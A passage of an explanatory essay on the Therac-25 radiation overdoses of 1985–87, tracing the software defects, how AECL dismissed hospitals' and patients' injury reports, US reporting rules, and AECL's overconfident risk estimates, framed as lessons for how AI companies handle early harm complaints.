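# How AECL dismissed reports of harm from the Therac-25, and how AI companies should handle early complaints of harm

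## The Therac-25 and the people who could report its failures

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian state, designed, sold and serviced it. Eleven went into use, five in the United States and six in Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Three died of the overdose or its complications, and the other three suffered radiation burns. No government held an official inquiry. Most of what outsiders know comes from *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which draws on lawsuits, depositions and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner had little access to AECL's development records.

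Five of the six patients felt something wrong during the treatment itself, and AECL repeatedly answered reports of injury by ruling out the machine as the cause. Those patients made harm complaints. A harm complaint is a statement by a user, an operator or a third party that a system hurt someone or nearly did, whether or not anyone yet knows the cause. Companies that sell AI systems now receive harm complaints too, and their first job is intake, which means receiving the complaint, recording it and passing it to someone able to act. The next is triage, which means deciding how urgently someone must examine each complaint and who that should be. An incident, in the broad sense, is an event in which someone alleges or finds that a system contributed to harm, though legal definitions are narrower.

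### The beam and the turntable

A medical linear accelerator accelerates electrons into a high-energy beam that destroys tumours. Electrons don't travel far into tissue, so they suit shallow tumours. To treat deeper ones, the machine fires the beam at a target, which gives off X-rays that travel further. The Therac-25 offered both modes, so a hospital that might have needed two machines could buy one. AECL had also found a way to fold the beam's path back on itself, so a 25-million-electron-volt accelerator took up much less space.

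The two modes needed very different beams. In electron mode, the beam itself reached the patient after scanning magnets had spread it to a safe concentration. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter below the target, called the flattener, evened out the X-rays but absorbed most of them. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the machine therefore needed a beam current about 100 times greater than in electron mode to deliver a useful dose.

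A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. One position held the scanning magnets for electron mode, and another held the target and flattener for X-rays. In a third, the "field light" position, a steel mirror and an ordinary lamp showed the operator where the beam would land on the patient. The beam was not supposed to come on in this position. Three small switches signaled the turntable's position to the computer.

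If the machine ran its X-ray current while the turntable was in either of the other positions, the patient received a raw or barely spread beam. A normal single treatment was about 200 rads, the unit doctors then used for absorbed dose. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. According to *Therac-25 Case Narrative and Teaching Tools*, a set of course materials, the unprotected beam could deliver 15,000 to 20,000 rads in one treatment, though to a small area.

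### Software in place of interlocks

Older machines guarded against this with interlocks, devices that prevent a machine from operating in an unsafe state regardless of commands from the operator or the software. AECL and a French company, CGR, had earlier built the Therac-6 and the Therac-20 by adding a computer to designs that already worked without one. The computer made those machines more convenient to use. The Therac-20 still had independent circuits to monitor beam scanning, as well as mechanical interlocks.

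AECL decided not to duplicate all of that safety hardware in the Therac-25. The computer positioned the turntable and also checked its position. One programmer had written the software in assembly language over several years, starting from Therac-6 code. The software also reused parts of the Therac-20 software, which AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the machine onto the market through a procedure that required AECL only to show that it was substantially equivalent to a product already on sale. Huff (2003), in *A History of the Introduction and Shut Down of Therac-25*, calls that claim optimistic, given how much of the safety system had moved into software.

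The Therac-20 had protective circuits that the Therac-25 lacked, and they kept the beam off when a bug that the two machines shared occurred. At a radiation therapy school in Chicago, the Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began to practise, sometimes three times a week, and then the problem stopped for months. After the Therac-25 accidents, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, found that the students were triggering the bug by editing in unusual ways at the console. For years nobody had reason to recognise these events as near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but did not.

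### The editing defect and the counter defect

The Therac-25 ran several software tasks at once, and they passed information through shared memory without proper coordination, so the result of a command could depend on its timing. Investigators eventually found two faults of this kind.

The editing defect caused both overdoses at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler, in March and April 1986. Leveson and Turner reconstruct it from AECL's own description to the FDA, and the sequence ran roughly as follows:

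1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, since most treatments used X-rays, and moved down to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The software registered data entry as complete.
2. One routine loaded the beam settings for X-ray mode and started to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. The operator noticed the slip, moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" for electron, and returned to the command line before the eight seconds had passed.
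4. A separate routine picked up the correction and set the turntable for electron mode.
5. The magnet routine missed it. The programmer had meant this routine to check for edits throughout the delay, but the code cleared the flag that enabled the check after the first of several passes.

The screen now showed electron mode and the turntable was in the electron position, but the beam was still set for X-ray mode. The software appears to have had no check for this mismatch. An operator who worked slowly would never cause the mismatch. Before the first installation, operators had complained that data entry took too long, so AECL made it faster by letting them copy values with a quick series of carriage returns.

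The counter defect occurred later in the process, and AECL found it after an overdose in January 1987 at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State. While the machine waited for setup to finish, a routine ran several hundred times, adding one to a variable named Class3 on each pass. The software checked the turntable position only when Class3 was not zero. The variable occupied a single byte, which can hold nothing larger than 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. At Yakima the operator pressed the "set" button at exactly that moment, with the turntable still in the field-light position. The beam came on at full energy with no target in its path and no scanning. AECL repaired the defect by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero value on each pass instead of adding to it.

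Nobody can now establish which errors caused the other three overdoses. Ed Miller, an FDA official, thought the counter defect had probably caused the one at Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, which AECL had attributed to a faulty switch. Leveson and Turner treat the individual bugs as less important than a design that let a single software error harm a patient.

### Why an overdose looked like an underdose

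An operator who doubted the machine would naturally check the dose display, but during an overdose the display showed too low a dose. The machine measured its beam with ion chambers, a type of radiation detector. Each treatment mode had its own chamber, mounted on the turntable, and *System Safety*, another of the course texts, notes that each chamber could measure only the range of intensity expected in its mode. Above that range a chamber saturates, and its reading stops rising as the radiation increases.

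In the March accident at Tyler, the console showed 6 monitor units (the machine's own count of its output) delivered out of 202 requested, or about 3%. Later simulations put the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in under a second, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 prescribed. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, also got a reading that was too low when he reproduced the fault after the second accident. He first measured about 804 rads, realised that his chamber had saturated, adjusted his equipment and got a figure somewhere above 4,000. AECL measured 25,000. Some of that spread may be real, because different clinics got very different doses when they simulated the faults.

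The field-light position had no ion chamber because AECL expected no beam there. After the 1987 overdose at Yakima, the console displayed 7 rads, all from two film exposures taken earlier. AECL's preliminary measurements suggested that the patient could have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads.

The patient was the only remaining source of evidence. Patients normally feel no pain during radiation treatment, and staff told them to expect at most something like a mild sunburn. A patient who reported heat, burning or a shock the instant the beam came on was therefore describing something that was not a normal part of treatment. These reports were crude evidence, because patients could not tell what dose they had received or distinguish a radiation burn from an electric shock, which is what the first Tyler patient thought he had felt. But patients could tell that something violent had happened, and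 they were right about that even though the console was wrong.

### The operator's position

The operator sat outside a heavily shielded room, connected to the patient only by a television monitor and an intercom. The console reported faults in cryptic messages, some of them only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64. According to an FDA memorandum written after one of the accidents, the operator's manual did not mention the codes, the maintenance manual listed them without explanation, and nothing suggested they could mean danger to a patient. The program also did not warn the operator when the ion chambers saturated. In both Tyler accidents the console showed "Malfunction 54", which a sheet on the side of the machine described as a "dose input 2" error. An AECL technician later testified that this meant a dose either too high or too low. AECL had expected only its own developers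 to see such messages.

The machine could stop a treatment in two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset everything. After a "treatment pause", the operator could resume by pressing the "P" key, for "proceed", and could do this up to five times before having to reset. Malfunction 54 caused a pause, as did many trivial faults, and a reading of almost no dose was one of the conditions that allowed a retry. The software therefore let the operator turn the beam on again when another dose could do the most harm, and the low reading on the screen seemed to justify it.

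Pressing the key was also routine. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, all attributed to underdoses. One operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She also testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she understood an overdose to be virtually impossible. The schedule also encouraged operators to continue, since one operator might treat 30 patients in a day. Operators would often repeat a treatment that had stopped short to make up the prescribed dose. Few people in that job would have concluded from a complaint of burning that the display was wrong.

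### Who had to report what

To reach anyone who could compare it with others, a patient's complaint had to go to the operator, then to the hospital's physicist or managers, then to AECL, and then to the FDA. In 1985, US law required reporting only at the last step. Under a rule in force since December 1984, manufacturers and importers had to tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either. Hospitals did not have to report anything to the FDA or the manufacturer.

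Even the last step was weak in this case, because it is doubtful how far the rule directly bound AECL, a Canadian company. The rule defined a manufacturer as a firm that had to register with the FDA, and FDA's *Medical Device Reporting Regulation History* records that the agency did not apply the rule to foreign manufacturers until July 1996, although importers were covered. AECL did file an accident report with the FDA on 15 April 1986, four days after the second Tyler overdose, but the Texas health department had already told the FDA about Tyler.

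For *Medical Devices* (1986), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, asked a representative sample of community hospitals about problems with ten types of device during 1984. The FDA did not know about 99% of these problems. Hospitals had told an outside organisation, usually the manufacturer or a distributor, about roughly half of them, and 83% of those reports were oral, so they left little trace. When a problem had injured a patient, hospitals told an outside organisation less than half the time. In *Medical Devices* (1989), his testimony to Congress as head of GAO, Bowsher called it disturbing that hospital staff were less likely to report a problem that injured someone than one that did not. The survey covers the year before the manufacturers' rule took effect, but GAO expected the rule to help only slightly, because manufacturers cannot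 pass on problems that hospitals do not report to them.

The *Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990* extended the duty to report to hospitals. A hospital had to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days of learning that a device had probably caused or contributed to a death. It had to report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if it did not know who had made the device. The act also addressed two obstacles to reporting. A hospital counted as aware of whatever its medical staff learned in the course of their duties, so managers could not claim that nobody had told them. Private parties also could not use a hospital's report as evidence in a civil suit unless the person who made it knew it was false.

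The hospitals' duty to report took effect in November 1991. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that manufacturers' reports had almost quadrupled, but that hospitals and similar facilities had failed to report about 5,000 deaths that the law may have required them to report. The FDA could not keep up with the reports it received. It gave priority to deaths and serious injuries, and almost 50,000 malfunction reports, which might have given warning before anyone was hurt, waited nearly two years for review.

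## What patients and hospitals reported, and what AECL answered

Hospitals told AECL directly about five of the six injuries, within days in four cases and after a month or two in the other. AECL received a physicist's question and later a lawsuit about the first injury, at Kennestone in Georgia, and the two sides disagree on when the lawsuit arrived. AECL told three hospitals that the machine could not have done what they described. It did accept that something had gone wrong at Hamilton, and by 1987 it had stopped arguing that an overdose was impossible.

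Leveson and Turner quote letters, FDA memos and sworn testimony that record some of these exchanges. The only record of the others is what people at the hospitals remembered, in some cases nine years later.

### Kennestone, June 1985

On 3 June 1985 a 61-year-old woman went to the Kennestone Regional Oncology Center in Marietta, Georgia, for electron treatment near her collarbone, after surgeons had removed a tumour from her breast. *Fatal Dose* (Rose, 1994), a magazine article based partly on interviews, names her as Katie Yarborough, a manicurist, and says it was her twelfth session. When the beam came on she felt a "red-hot sensation". "You burned me," she told the technician, who replied that this was not possible. Her skin felt warm but showed no mark.

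Tim Still, the hospital's physicist, phoned AECL and asked whether the Therac-25 could run in electron mode without the scanning that spreads the beam. Three days later AECL's engineers called back to say it could not. He had described the hazard almost exactly. It is less clear whether he told AECL that anyone had been hurt, but according to *Therac-25 Case Narrative and Teaching Tools*, he did not. The sources also disagree on whether he called soon after the treatment or about two weeks later, when the burn was obvious.

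Yarborough's doctors had no better explanation. Her skin reddened and swelled, her shoulder seized up, and she went into an Atlanta hospital with spasms. Her oncologist at first attributed the reddening to the cancer or a normal reaction, and her doctors kept sending her back to the same machine. Still saw a matching red patch on her back about two weeks after the overdose. He told Rose he had said at the time that it looked like the mark an electron beam makes when it leaves the body. The centre's director of radiation oncology later said the staff were confused because they had never seen an overdose that large.

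That night Still tried to reproduce the accident. He told Rose that whenever he changed any part of Yarborough's prescribed settings, the safety system shut off the beam. He also had no paper record of the treatment, because the console's printout function had been off that day.

Still then told colleagues and an outside professional body about the problem. He told Rose that AECL responded with an "intimidating phone call," in which the caller warned him that such talk was libel unless he had proof, and that he had better stop. Rose doesn't date the call or name the caller, and no published document confirms it. If the call happened as Still remembers, someone at AECL knew in 1985 that a hospital physicist was blaming the machine for something serious.

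Still estimated later that Yarborough had received one or two doses of 15,000 to 20,000 rads, and did not believe that less than 8,000 could have caused the injury. Surgeons had to remove her breast, two skin grafts failed, and she lost the use of her arm. She sued AECL and the hospital that autumn. Her lawyer, Bill Bird, recalled that AECL revealed little in its written answers to questions and settled once he moved to question its staff under oath. Yarborough died in a road accident in 1990. As far as Leveson and Turner could establish, nobody told the FDA about her injury until after the Tyler accidents in 1986.

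### Hamilton, July 1985

The second overdose came seven weeks after the first, on 26 July 1985, at the Ontario Cancer Foundation's clinic in Hamilton. The patient was a 40-year-old woman on her 24th treatment for cervical cancer. After five seconds the machine stopped, and the console showed an "H-tilt" error, a treatment pause and "no dose". The operator pressed "P" four times, with the same result each time. After the fifth pause the machine required a full reset. A hospital technician checked it and found nothing wrong.

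The patient said she had felt burning in her hip, like an "electric tingling shock". Staff treated six more people on the machine that day. When she came back on 29 July with pain and a badly swollen hip, the clinic suspected an overdose, took the machine out of service and told AECL about the apparent injury. She went into hospital the next day.

AECL responded to this report by sending an engineer and notifying the regulators in both countries. Its engineers could not reproduce the failure, but they suspected that one of the turntable's position switches had failed momentarily. They wired in the suspected error and found two weaknesses. A single broken connection could give the computer an ambiguous reading of the turntable's position, and the plunger that locked the turntable could engage when the turntable was well out of place. AECL corrected both in September 1985 and told hospitals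 that the machine was now safer by "at least five orders of magnitude".

AECL was much less confident with the FDA than with the hospitals that relied on the repair. In its final report on the accident, AECL conceded that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause of the accident". The company's quality assurance manager later testified that tests of the suspect switch had been "inconclusive". AECL told other users about a problem with the turntable, but those users say it never told them that a patient had been injured.

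Others who examined the Hamilton accident wanted more than new switches. In September a consultant for the clinic recommended a separate device, independent of the computer, to check the turntable's position. Gordon Symonds, of Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau, criticised the machine's hardware and software in a report. On 8 November the bureau asked AECL to change the machine so that a dose-rate fault ended the treatment and the operator could not continue with one key. AECL instead cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. In January 1986 the clinic's lawyer wrote to AECL about continuing turntable trouble, including four incidents at Hamilton, and asked again for an independent check. AECL did not install one at that stage, and according to Leveson the clinic eventually installed one itself.

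The patient died of her cancer on 3 November 1985. According to the autopsy report, she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation damage if she had lived. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads.

### Yakima, December 1985

The third patient, a woman receiving radiation at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State, is the only one of the six not known to have felt anything during treatment. In December 1985, her right hip turned red in parallel stripes. The staff did not decide that this was abnormal until January or February, so they continued treating her on the same machine until 6 January.

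The staff looked hard for a cause. The Therac-25 used slotted trays that could have produced stripes, but the hospital had thrown the trays away before anyone tried to compare them with the burn. Chemotherapy would have affected the other places where she had received radiation, and it would not have left stripes. Then the staff learned that she slept with a heating pad, which had parallel wires inside. They X-rayed the pad, but the wires did not match the marks.

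On 31 January 1986 the hospital wrote to AECL, and its staff also spoke by phone to the company's technical support supervisor. His written reply of 24 February is the clearest denial that survives. He wrote that "after careful consideration" AECL believed the damage "could not have been produced by any malfunction of the Therac-25", nor by an operator's mistake, and he gave two pages of technical reasons. He added that "no other instances of similar damage" had apparently occurred, in this patient or anyone else, and closed by saying that AECL had, "as is normal practice", brought the matter to its Hazards Committee.

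Nothing shows what the committee did. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a web page that reproduces Leveson's analysis of the causes, AECL did not investigate. Government agencies could not have stepped in because, as Leveson notes, they did not know about the injury.

The hospital wanted to know whether a Therac-25 could have burned a patient's hip. Nobody at Yakima could have guessed from the letter that AECL had investigated an apparent case of this seven months earlier. Rose suggests a more generous reading of the sentence about similar damage, in which the supervisor may have meant the striped pattern, which no earlier patient is known to have had.

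The hospital accepted AECL's reply and recorded the injury as "cause unknown". In a report written after its second accident, the hospital's physicist explained that the staff had not believed the injury was an overdose because AECL had just installed new safety devices, and he cited the company's figure for the improvement. David Judd, a physicist at Yakima, told Rose much the same in an interview: "Based on that letter we figured it couldn't be the machine."

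In February 1987 the hospital examined the woman again and found that she had a chronic ulcer, dead tissue under the skin and constant pain. Surgery and skin grafts relieved her symptoms, and she was alive in 1993 with a minor disability and some scarring. The sources give no figure for her dose. Rose calls it similar to the Hamilton dose, but the hospital concluded that it must have been much lower than the dose in its second accident, because her reaction was milder and the tissue took six to eight months to die. The hospital's conclusion is better evidence because its staff had examined her.

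### Tyler, March and April 1986

Ray Cox, an oilfield worker, came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler on 21 March 1986 for his ninth treatment, on his upper back. When the beam came on, he heard a buzzing sound and felt a thump and heat, as if someone had poured hot coffee on him. He knew from earlier sessions that this was wrong and started to get up. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so the operator didn't know this was happening and pressed "P" to proceed with the treatment. This time he felt as if electricity were going through his arm and his hand were leaving his body. He went to the door and pounded on it until she opened it.

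A doctor examined Cox at once and saw intense reddening, but suspected only an electric shock and sent him home. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, found the machine's calibration normal, and the centre kept treating patients with it for the rest of the day.

The next day the centre shut the machine down for tests. Two AECL engineers, one local and one from the company's home office in Canada, spent a day on it and could not reproduce the "Malfunction 54" message the operator had seen. The home-office engineer reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. Hager says he then asked AECL whether it had heard of any other overexposures, and that its staff, including the quality assurance manager, told him they knew of none.

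AECL's engineers suggested that the hospital might have an electrical problem. An independent engineering firm checked this thoroughly, found no grounding fault, and reported that the machine did not seem able to give anyone a shock. This left AECL without an explanation, but no one reconsidered the possibility of an overdose. The centre returned the machine to service on 7 April, satisfied that it was working properly.

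The accounts of what AECL told the Tyler hospital come from the hospital itself, and no letter like the one to Yakima has been found. A hospital source who spoke to Rose anonymously recalled AECL people "telling us it couldn't hurt anybody when they knew it could". This supports Hager's memory of what AECL said, but an anonymous hospital source is weak evidence of what the engineers knew.

Over the following weeks Cox lost the use of his left arm and had bouts of vomiting. Doctors eventually found that radiation had damaged his spinal cord. He became paralysed in both legs, lost his speech when a vocal cord stopped working, and died five months after the accident. Simulations later put his dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads.

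Verdon Kidd, a 66-year-old bus driver with skin cancer on the side of his face, was being treated on 11 April, four days after the machine returned to use. The same operator made the same typing mistake and corrected it in the same way. This time the intercom worked, and she heard a loud noise. She ran in and found Kidd moaning for help and pulling off the tape that held his head. When she asked what he felt, he said "fire". He described to Hager a blow to the face, a bright flash and a noise like eggs frying in a pan. He kept asking what had happened to him. Much of this comes from the operator's sworn deposition.

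The operator went straight to Hager and told him that another patient seemed to have a burn. Hager immediately took the machine out of service and phoned AECL. The next day an AECL engineer called to say that he could not reproduce the error. Hager and the operator had worked out how to trigger it, and the engineer succeeded only after Hager explained that the typing had to be fast. Two days after the accident, AECL reported that it had measured 25,000 rads. One of its engineers attributed the frying sound Kidd had described to the ion chambers saturating.

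Kidd died on 1 May. The autopsy found an acute radiation injury to his brain and brain stem. His complaint was no more precise than Cox's three weeks earlier, and the console had shown the same message both times. But Hager now had two burned patients and an operator who remembered exactly which keys she had pressed.

### Yakima, January 1987

By the sixth accident AECL no longer disputed that the machine could overdose people. On 17 January 1987 a man with terminal cancer was due to receive 86 rads in total at Yakima, most of it as X-rays. The beam came on, the console showed no dose, and after five or six seconds the machine paused. The operator pressed "P" and the machine paused again, with "flatness" as the reason. He heard the patient say something over the intercom but could not make it out, so he went in. The patient said he had felt a "burning sensation" in his chest.

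A burn developed that day over the whole treatment area. Four days later it had turned into stripes that matched the slots in the tray and looked much like the burn the hospital had recorded a year earlier as "cause unknown".

AECL began an investigation and told users to check the turntable's position by eye before turning on the beam. Its first tests indicated that the machine was working perfectly. Meanwhile, the hospital's physicist exposed film with the turntable in the field-light position, and the result appeared to match a film the operator had forgotten to remove from under the patient. After a week of checking hardware, AECL decided that hardware alone was probably not responsible. It then examined the software and found the counter defect.

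An AECL quality assurance manager told the FDA that the changes planned after the Tyler accidents would have prevented this one. Nine months after Tyler, AECL had not installed them. The patient died in April from complications of the overdose, which may have reached 8,000 to 10,000 rads. His survivors sued, alleging that the overdose had shortened his life and caused him needless pain, and the case ended in a settlement.

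This second burn led the hospital's staff to reconsider the woman's 1985 injury, because the same thing had happened to someone else. Nothing about her own injury had changed in a way that refuted AECL's two pages of reasons.

### What AECL knew when it replied

The table sets each reply beside what AECL had already heard. The Kennestone lawsuit appears with a qualification, because its date is in dispute.

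| Accident | What reached AECL | AECL's reply, and how we know of it | What AECL already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennestone, 3 June 1985 | A phoned question about an unscanned electron beam, then a lawsuit | Not possible (Still's account of a phone call) | A "cursor up" software problem, which it thought it had fixed |
| Hamilton, 26 July 1985 | The clinic's report of an apparent radiation injury | A switch had probably failed, and the repaired machine was far safer (AECL's letters and its report to the FDA) | Still's question |
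| Yakima, December 1985 | A letter and a phone conversation | The machine could not have done it, and there were apparently no similar cases (AECL's letter of 24 February 1986) | Hamilton, Still's question, and requests for an independent turntable check; also the Kennestone lawsuit, if it arrived in 1985 |
| Tyler, 21 March 1986 | The hospital's report, followed by an inspection | An overdose was impossible, AECL knew of no others, and the cause might be electrical (mainly Hager's account) | Hamilton and the Yakima complaint; also the Kennestone lawsuit, which AECL itself says arrived that month |
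| Tyler, 11 April 1986 | Hager's phone call | AECL could not reproduce the fault, then confirmed an overdose (Hager's account, and AECL's report to the FDA) | All of the above, and the first Tyler injury |
| Yakima, 17 January 1987 | The hospital's report | AECL investigated, warned users and found a second software defect (FDA and AECL documents) | All five earlier injuries, and the FDA's finding that the machine was defective |

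AECL's quality control manager testified in one of the Tyler lawsuits that the "cursor up" problem had appeared in the service mode that technicians used for maintenance, at Kennestone and one other clinic, in February or March 1985 and again that summer. Both times AECL believed it had fixed the software. The overdoses at Tyler followed use of the cursor-up key, but Leveson and Turner say there is no way to determine whether the problems were related.

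AECL and the hospital physicists give incompatible dates for when the company learned of the lawsuit. AECL's quality assurance manager wrote to the FDA on 19 August 1986 that the company had received it in March 1986. He wrote that the incident "was never reported to AECL prior to this date", although Still had asked "some rather odd questions". According to Hager, who was repeating what Still had told him, the patient sued in October 1985, the hospital told AECL about the suit informally, and the company received official notice in November. An FDA reviewer also gave November 1985 as the date of official notice, and asked in the same memo whether AECL should have known about the software problems before the Texas accidents.

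Leveson and Turner accept the earlier date. They write that the patient sued on 13 November 1985 and conclude that some AECL administrators must have known of the accident from then on. Part of the gap between the dates may exist because a lawsuit can reach a defendant long after it is filed, but that delay would not explain the official notice that Hager and the FDA reviewer both date to November.

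A company's lawyers can also know about a lawsuit without its engineers hearing of it. *Therac-25 Case Narrative and Teaching Tools* found no evidence that anyone passed word of the Georgia case to the engineers who dealt with later accidents. If nobody did, the people who went to Tyler may have believed what they said about Georgia.

They could not have been right about Hamilton, though. AECL had sent an engineer there, redesigned part of the machine as a result, and reported the problem to two governments. Perhaps its staff thought of Hamilton as a switch failure they had dealt with, and did not count it when Hager asked about overexposures. Even so, if Hager remembers the conversation correctly, the answer was false whichever date is right for the lawsuit.

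### How reliable the account is

AECL has given only a brief account of its own. When Rose asked for interviews in 1994, the company declined and faxed her a statement its lawyers had approved. In it, AECL said that when accidents occurred "during the 1986 to 1988 time-frame", AECL Medical "reacted quickly to investigate and inform" the Canadian and American authorities. Rose points out that three of the six accidents had happened before 1986.

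The statement is partly right for the period it covers. AECL had engineers at Tyler the day after Cox's injury, and it filed a report with the FDA four days after Kidd's. But in February 1986, also within that period, AECL took more than three weeks to tell Yakima that its machine could not be responsible. The quick visit to Tyler also doesn't excuse what the engineers reportedly told the hospital.

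In the statement, AECL also complained that Leveson and Turner's article "does not in places accurately describe the events" and gave the company too little credit for its fast response. Rose asked AECL's spokesman, Egon Frech, which parts were wrong. He answered that the errors were "in the area of detail" and that the company did not want to go into them. Theratronics, which had taken over AECL's medical business, also declined to be interviewed.

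The article does contain slips. *Major event time line*, the chronology published with it, dates the Georgia lawsuit to October 1985, while the text gives the date as 13 November. The chronology also lists the Hamilton clinic as investigating the "first accident" in February 1987 and concluding that there was an overdose. According to the text, a similar investigation took place at Yakima that month, and Hamilton had suspected an overdose as early as July 1985. Neither slip affects the account of what AECL told the hospitals. AECL may have had more serious errors in mind, but it would not identify any, so its objection cannot be checked.

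There are better reasons to be cautious about Leveson and Turner's article. Many of the documents they relied on are not public, and the journal did not print references to them, so readers cannot check the quotations against the original letters. Leveson and Turner also warn that the documents themselves may be wrong. Symonds and the FDA's Ed Miller, who had both dealt with AECL as regulators, commented on drafts, and several of the article's referees had apparently been closely involved in the accidents. Their input probably made the article more accurate, but it also meant that AECL's critics contributed more to it than AECL did.

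Leveson had also served as an expert witness in two of the lawsuits, according to Rose, who does not say which side called her. An expert witness sees evidence that outsiders do not, but has a professional stake in one interpretation of it. All the lawsuits were settled, so no court ruled on the competing accounts.

Later retellings do little to settle the matter, because most of them draw on the same article. Leveson's later account is a revision of it, the course materials reprint long extracts, and Rose says that it supplied much of her information. Rose adds interviews, but these are memories of events eight or nine years old from people who had reason to be angry with AECL. But Still told Rose that the Therac-25 was "still an awesome machine" and that regulators had afterwards treated AECL too harshly, though he thought the company's arrogance had brought that on.

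Some of these denials are therefore better supported than others. The one to Yakima is the best supported, because AECL put it in writing and Leveson and Turner quote it. The answer to Still's first question is nearly as well supported, since AECL's letter to the FDA confirms that he had asked about something odd. The evidence that AECL told Tyler there had been no other accidents comes mainly from Hager, with some support from Rose's unnamed source. Still is the only source for the libel threat.

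## Why AECL explained the reports away

In March 1983, a few months after the Therac-25 went on sale, AECL calculated the machine's chances of failing dangerously. It put the chance of the computer choosing the wrong treatment mode, one of the worst failures, at four in a billion. If AECL believed this figure, it had good reason to look for another cause when a patient complained of burning.

### The 1983 fault tree

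AECL used fault-tree analysis, in which engineers start from an accident and work back to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures could cause the accident, they add the probabilities to get an approximate total. If several independent failures must happen together, they multiply the probabilities. The result covers only the failures the engineers thought to include.

AECL's safety analysis apparently included only hardware failures. Leveson and Turner list three assumptions from its final report. The first was that testing had reduced programming errors, and any that remained were left out of the analysis. The second was that software does not deteriorate through wear or copying. The third was that computer errors come from faulty components or random disturbances, such as electromagnetic noise.

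The second assumption is true, but software can fail without wearing out. The editing and counter defects were programming mistakes that needed only the right timing to cause an overdose.

On these assumptions, AECL gave "computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10^-11 and "computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 x 10^-9. It did not justify either number. At best, the second was the probability that a component failure would make the computer select the wrong mode, a much narrower event than the label describes.

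No published document shows anyone at AECL consulting this figure when a hospital complained, but the company's investigations reflect the same thinking. AECL blamed a switch at Hamilton, and in January 1987 it spent a week checking hardware before it examined the software. It had some technical excuse. Software acts by sending commands to physical parts, and Leveson and Turner point out that a software error can therefore always look like a momentary hardware failure unless the machine records its internal state. The Therac-25 recorded very little, and when hospitals asked for a printed audit trail in March 1987, AECL's quality assurance manager replied that the computer did not have enough memory.

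### "Five orders of magnitude"

There is direct evidence that AECL's other number misled people. In its letter of 16 September 1985, after the Hamilton repairs, the company claimed an improvement of five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. AECL had finished the same repairs at Yakima about ten days earlier. The Yakima hospital's physicist later calculated the claimed improvement as 10,000,000 percent. He wrote that after reading the claim, the staff "did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

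AECL seems to have persuaded itself too. According to Leveson, AECL used the same calculation as part of its evidence that the Therac-25 could not have burned the first Yakima patient.

Leveson and Turner could only guess how AECL had arrived at its figure of a 100,000-fold improvement in safety. A switch of this type typically has a failure probability of about 1 in 100,000, and AECL may have combined that with the figures for the other interlocks. Even if the calculation was correct for the switches, it did not apply to the whole machine. Suppose that faulty switch signals had caused nine-tenths of all overdoses. Eliminating those signals would have made the machine only ten times safer, because the other tenth of the overdoses would remain. For the machine to become 100,000 times safer, the switches would have had to cause all but one in 100,000 overdoses, but AECL had told the FDA that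 it could not be sure they had caused the one at Hamilton.

In September 1986, the company similarly told the FDA that the changes planned after Tyler would improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". By then the FDA was asking for a test plan and details of the software. After the second Yakima overdose, the FDA insisted on a hardware interlock for the turntable. About a week later, an FDA division director wrote that he was not convinced the software had no other faults that could seriously injure someone.

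### Trust in the console

*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) blames operators who trusted the machine over their own expertise and so disregarded troubling observations. That fits the technician at Kennestone who told Katie Yarborough that a burn was not possible, but it fits the operator at Tyler less well. She trusted the console because her instructors had taught her to, and she could neither see nor hear Ray Cox. When she heard Verdon Kidd three weeks later, she ran to him and reported his burn at once.

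The operators' trust also can't explain what AECL wrote, because AECL's staff knew more than the operators did. At least one of its technicians knew that "Malfunction 54" could mean the dose was too high.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that people ignored or discounted the incidents because of overconfidence in the design and poor risk assessment by operators and regulators. The FDA's response gives some support for including regulators. It put the recall that followed Hamilton in Class II, which covers products whose harm is likely to be temporary or reversible, or which are unlikely to cause serious harm, although the Hamilton patient had by then suffered enough damage to need a new hip. But not every regulator was complacent, since Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau had asked for changes to the machine by November 1985.

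### A long record of harmless treatments

According to Rose, the Kennestone machine had already given 20,000 treatments when it burned Yarborough. That is a lot for about six months of operation, and the figure may count every exposure separately. Tyler's machine had treated more than 500 patients over two years before it injured Cox. AECL also cited its testing. Its quality assurance manager told a users' meeting that the company had tested the software for 2,700 hours, but under questioning he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

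Leveson thinks AECL confused reliability with safety. The software had worked tens of thousands of times, so the company assumed it was safe. A medical physicist who wrote about the accidents in 1987 thought his whole field had perhaps been "spoiled by this success".

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than people tend to think. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of a rule for estimating the risk of a complication they have never seen. If the complication has probability p in each case, the chance of getting through n cases without one is (1 - p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n cases without a complication, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n.

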